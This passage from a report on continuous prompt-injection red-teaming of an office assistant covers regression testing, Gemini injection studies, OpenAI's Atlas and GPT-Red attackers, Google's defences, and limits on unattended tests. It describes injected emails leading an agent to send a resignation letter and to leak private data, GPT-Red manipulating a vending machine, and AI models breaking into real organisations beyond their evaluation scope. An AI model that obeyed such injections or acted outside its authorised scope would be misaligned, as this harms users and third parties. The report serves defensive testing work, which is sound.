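The tool can use both thresholds. When z exceeds the lower one, such as 1.5, the tool makes 300 new attempts on each version and alerts a person only if z for the new attempts exceeds 3. It should leave the original 100 attempts out of this second calculation, because it retests only when those attempts look bad.

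The team should also compare each version with the last one it formally accepted, instead of with the previous night's version. If the success rate rises by one percentage point a week for six weeks, no single weekly increase will stand out, but the total rise from 2% to 8% will.

Statistics shouldn't decide every alert. A tester should look at once if:

- a checked result shows the price list, or anything equally serious, leaving the company
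- a control that should always work, such as the mail rule, fails once
- an attack succeeds by a technique that matches none of the existing groups
- a success rate drops sharply without an obvious reason, since the scorer or the tool may have broken

Other new leads can wait for the usual ranking by harm, likelihood and effort.

### How a fixed set of attacks goes stale

A fixed set of test prompts loses its value as developers defend against it. Shi and colleagues, for example, tested 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0, but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to ignore injected instructions.

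The researchers then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The aim was to make the model leak a user's passport number, either by email or through a calendar event. The table gives the success rate of the best injection that each search found, measured on conversations the search had not used:

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
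|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model writes, another criticises | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 was clearly harder to attack, with success rates about 47 percentage points lower on average. But as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, someone who had seen only the fall from 92% to 18% would have badly overestimated its resistance. The old and new tests aren't exactly comparable because the 1,799 prompts involved different tools. All these tests also left out the extra safeguards in Google's products. When the researchers added a warning against revealing private information, the 94.6% success rate fell to 6.2%.

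Old attacks are useful for testing new defences as well as for checking old fixes. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences with three search methods. In eight of the 24 comparisons, injections designed against the undefended model worked better than those designed with the defence in place. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences interfere with the search without removing the weakness. A team should therefore run both old and fresh attacks.

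Fresh attacks find more failures but are a poor way to measure progress. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system that first covers each category of risk, then concentrates on those where it has found weaknesses. It found more failures than replaying fixed cases did on every target where the researchers could compare the two. They warn that its failure rates describe what the search found and don't estimate how common failures are in real use. The number of failures found could double in a month because the attacker improved, even if the system being tested hasn't changed.

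A team can avoid this confusion by recording where each attack came from. CART labels each test as replayed from a known case, adapted from one, inspired by one or newly invented. The office assistant's testers could use only the replayed cases for their trend line and treat the rest as a search for new leads. They should also keep the scorer fixed, because Zhang, Lv and colleagues found that different combinations of attacking and judging models produced different evidence. If the team replaces its scorer, it should score some old responses with both versions to see how much of any change in the results comes from the scorer.

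Even with these precautions, long-term trends can be hard to interpret. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists as an open problem how to measure true progress while models and defences both change.

Testers' discoveries keep the regression set useful. When a tester proves a new exploit, she adds the original attack to the set and uses the tool to generate variants. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, would add red-team discoveries to the standing tests immediately. Fresh automated attacks can also help if they add new techniques and not just new wording, a distinction *PIPETTE* (He et al.) draws.

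Some of the attacks should stay hidden from the developers, who may otherwise tune a filter until it blocks every attack in the set without making the assistant much safer. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI evaluation, recommends hiding or rotating parts of a benchmark and refreshing it as often as its subject changes. An annual refresh would be too slow for an assistant that gains a tool every month.

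### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a programme for a browser agent that can click and type on websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before settling on it. Outside attackers don't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage.

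In one demonstration, the attacker put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in external reports.

When OpenAI finds a new class of attack, it trains the agent against the attacks that still work and uses the attack records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. It had just retrained the agent in response to one such class and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company can also imitate attacks it sees in the wild and feed them into the same process. However, the post gives no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully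 solved.

By July 2026, OpenAI had built a more general attacker called GPT-Red. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) quotes one of GPT-Red's creators as saying that as agents take on a wider range of tasks, there are more ways to attack them and an attack could do more damage. GPT-Red trains alongside models that learn to resist it, so each side has to keep improving. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training every release since GPT-5.3.

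The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Earlier studies found a much smaller lead for automation. But OpenAI trained GPT-Red at the scale of some of its largest post-training jobs, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary company's tool could do.

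Measured failure rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and about 3.8% of another set of "stronger" injections. The lower figure is weaker evidence of security because OpenAI had trained the model against GPT-Red. At a 3.8% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

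GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office after practising in a simulation. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a $100 item for the same amount and cancelled another customer's order. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that new safeguards were still in testing. A company can therefore discover an attack well before it fixes the weakness, and may have to switch off a feature until then.

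OpenAI has also added a restriction that doesn't depend on finding the next attack. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and other services. OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. Users lose some functions, but there are fewer ways an injection could get in or data could get out.

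### Google's catalogue of attacks

Shi and colleagues found the first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but the work was too slow to repeat often enough as new versions arrived. Google DeepMind (2025) says this is why it built an automated system to keep testing the model.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google now protects Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google learns of new attacks from human red teams, automated tests, paid reports by outside researchers and public disclosures. Its security teams reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates one they already have, record its technique and harm, and assign it to someone. Another system then generates variants of it.

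Google can often respond before it retrains a model. A change of settings may block a dangerous sequence of tool calls or require the user's confirmation while engineers work on a broader defence. To measure how much a defence helps, Google runs simulated attacks through whole applications with the defence on and off. It divides the generated variants into training and validation sets so that it doesn't test a filter on the same examples it used to train it.

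This is a good design for measuring resistance to known techniques. Variants share the limits of their seeds, though, so Google still needs new discoveries from its red teams and outside researchers. Gavish reports fewer successful attacks but gives no rates, and the post is a company's description of its own work.

### Vendors' claims and independent assessment

Companies that can't build such a programme can buy one, but they should check the seller's claims closely. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* describes a customer-service AI company that tests its own products with Promptfoo. ASAPP claims to screen for more than 50 kinds of vulnerability, track the attack success rate after each model update, and find and fix weaknesses in real time. The announcement gives no success rates, false-alarm rates or repair times. It presents automated grading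 as a way to reduce human bias, but automated scorers also make mistakes. A buyer could ask ASAPP how many of its alerts a person reviewed, and how the success rate changed on attacks the developers hadn't seen.

Adversa AI's *Red teaming agentic AI* (2026) recommends periodic manual reviews for systems that matter little and rarely change, adds scheduled retests for moderate cases, and favours continuous testing for exposed systems that change often. The advice is plausible, but Adversa AI gives no data to support it and sells a testing platform. The company also concedes that automation doesn't replace expert judgement, and that results pile up unused if nobody is responsible for acting on them. These concessions carry more weight because they go against its commercial interest.

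There is also a strong case for periodic assessment by outsiders. People who build a system and its tests are likely to share blind spots, and their employer has a reason to prefer good news. The Stanford penetration-testing study suggested that a new tester can add a lot even after competent colleagues have finished. A customer may reasonably trust an outside report more than a supplier's dashboard.

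The outside testers should test both the assistant and the continuous testing programme. They could plant a harmless flaw in a test copy and see whether anyone receives an alert, or read a sample of the responses that the scorer passed. Like the company's own testers, they should begin without seeing the scan results.

An outside assessor needs relevant experience. Adversa AI warns that general red teams may miss attacks specific to AI. The company has an interest in saying so, but its warning fits the earlier evidence that testers can miss flaws outside their own background. Outside assessors may also be only partly independent. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from a company called Cathedral would join OpenAI's staff in using OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. Even a company with a large automated programme apparently sees value in bringing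 in new people for a limited period. But a joint exercise like this provides less independent evidence than an assessment in which outside assessors choose their own methods and publish their findings.

The company could reasonably run automated tests on the office assistant every night and before each release, have human testers spend a few hours each week on alerts and unguided testing, and commission an outside assessment once a year. It should bring the outside assessment forward if it gives the assistant a powerful new tool, such as the ability to make payments.

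### Limits on tests that run unattended

An automated attacker can do serious damage if it reaches the wrong system. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The research organisation METR later reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another evaluation that same month. These evaluations measured the models' own hacking ability, so they were more dangerous than sending hostile invitations to an office assistant. But any team that gives an attacking agent tools and network access faces the same basic problem. Telling the agent to stay within scope is not enough, because it may misunderstand the instruction or fail to follow it.

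The company should put five limits in place before anyone leaves the tests running overnight.

The company's written permission for testing should list the systems, accounts, dates and types of attack it covers, and it has to be updated when the system changes. When the developer connects the office assistant to another company's chat service, attacks could reach that company's servers, and the assistant's owner can't give permission for that. The affected tests should therefore stop when a connector is added, and resume only after somebody has updated the scope.

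Unattended attacks should run on a copy of the assistant that can't reach the live mail system or the internet. If a test needs an outside service, the team should allow only that service's address in the network settings. Testers should try to reach a forbidden address themselves before the first run and again whenever the setup changes.

The office assistant's test copy should contain invented prices, employees and passwords. To test agents, CART uses mock tools, which record an action without carrying it out, and planted markers that reveal an unsafe choice. The test copy could similarly accept a call to send an email and record the recipient without sending it. A tester should authorise and watch the few tests that need the live system.

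Nightly testing needs a spending cap. A run that makes 1,200 attempts at five cents each costs $60, but if a software error makes the tool repeat every attempt 100 times, the bill will be $6,000 by morning. The cap should be on the account that pays for the models, where the attacking agent can't change it. The team also needs to limit the number of attempts and the running time, since too many requests can slow down a service even when each one costs almost nothing.

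The agent should have a stop switch that cancels its credentials, closes its network connections and clears any queued attacks in one action. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, and stopping only the main program could leave other processes running. The switch should also trigger automatically, for example if a planted marker appears outside the test copy or the agent contacts an address that isn't on the approved list. Before the first overnight run, the person on call should practise using the switch and check that the attacks don't start again when the server restarts.
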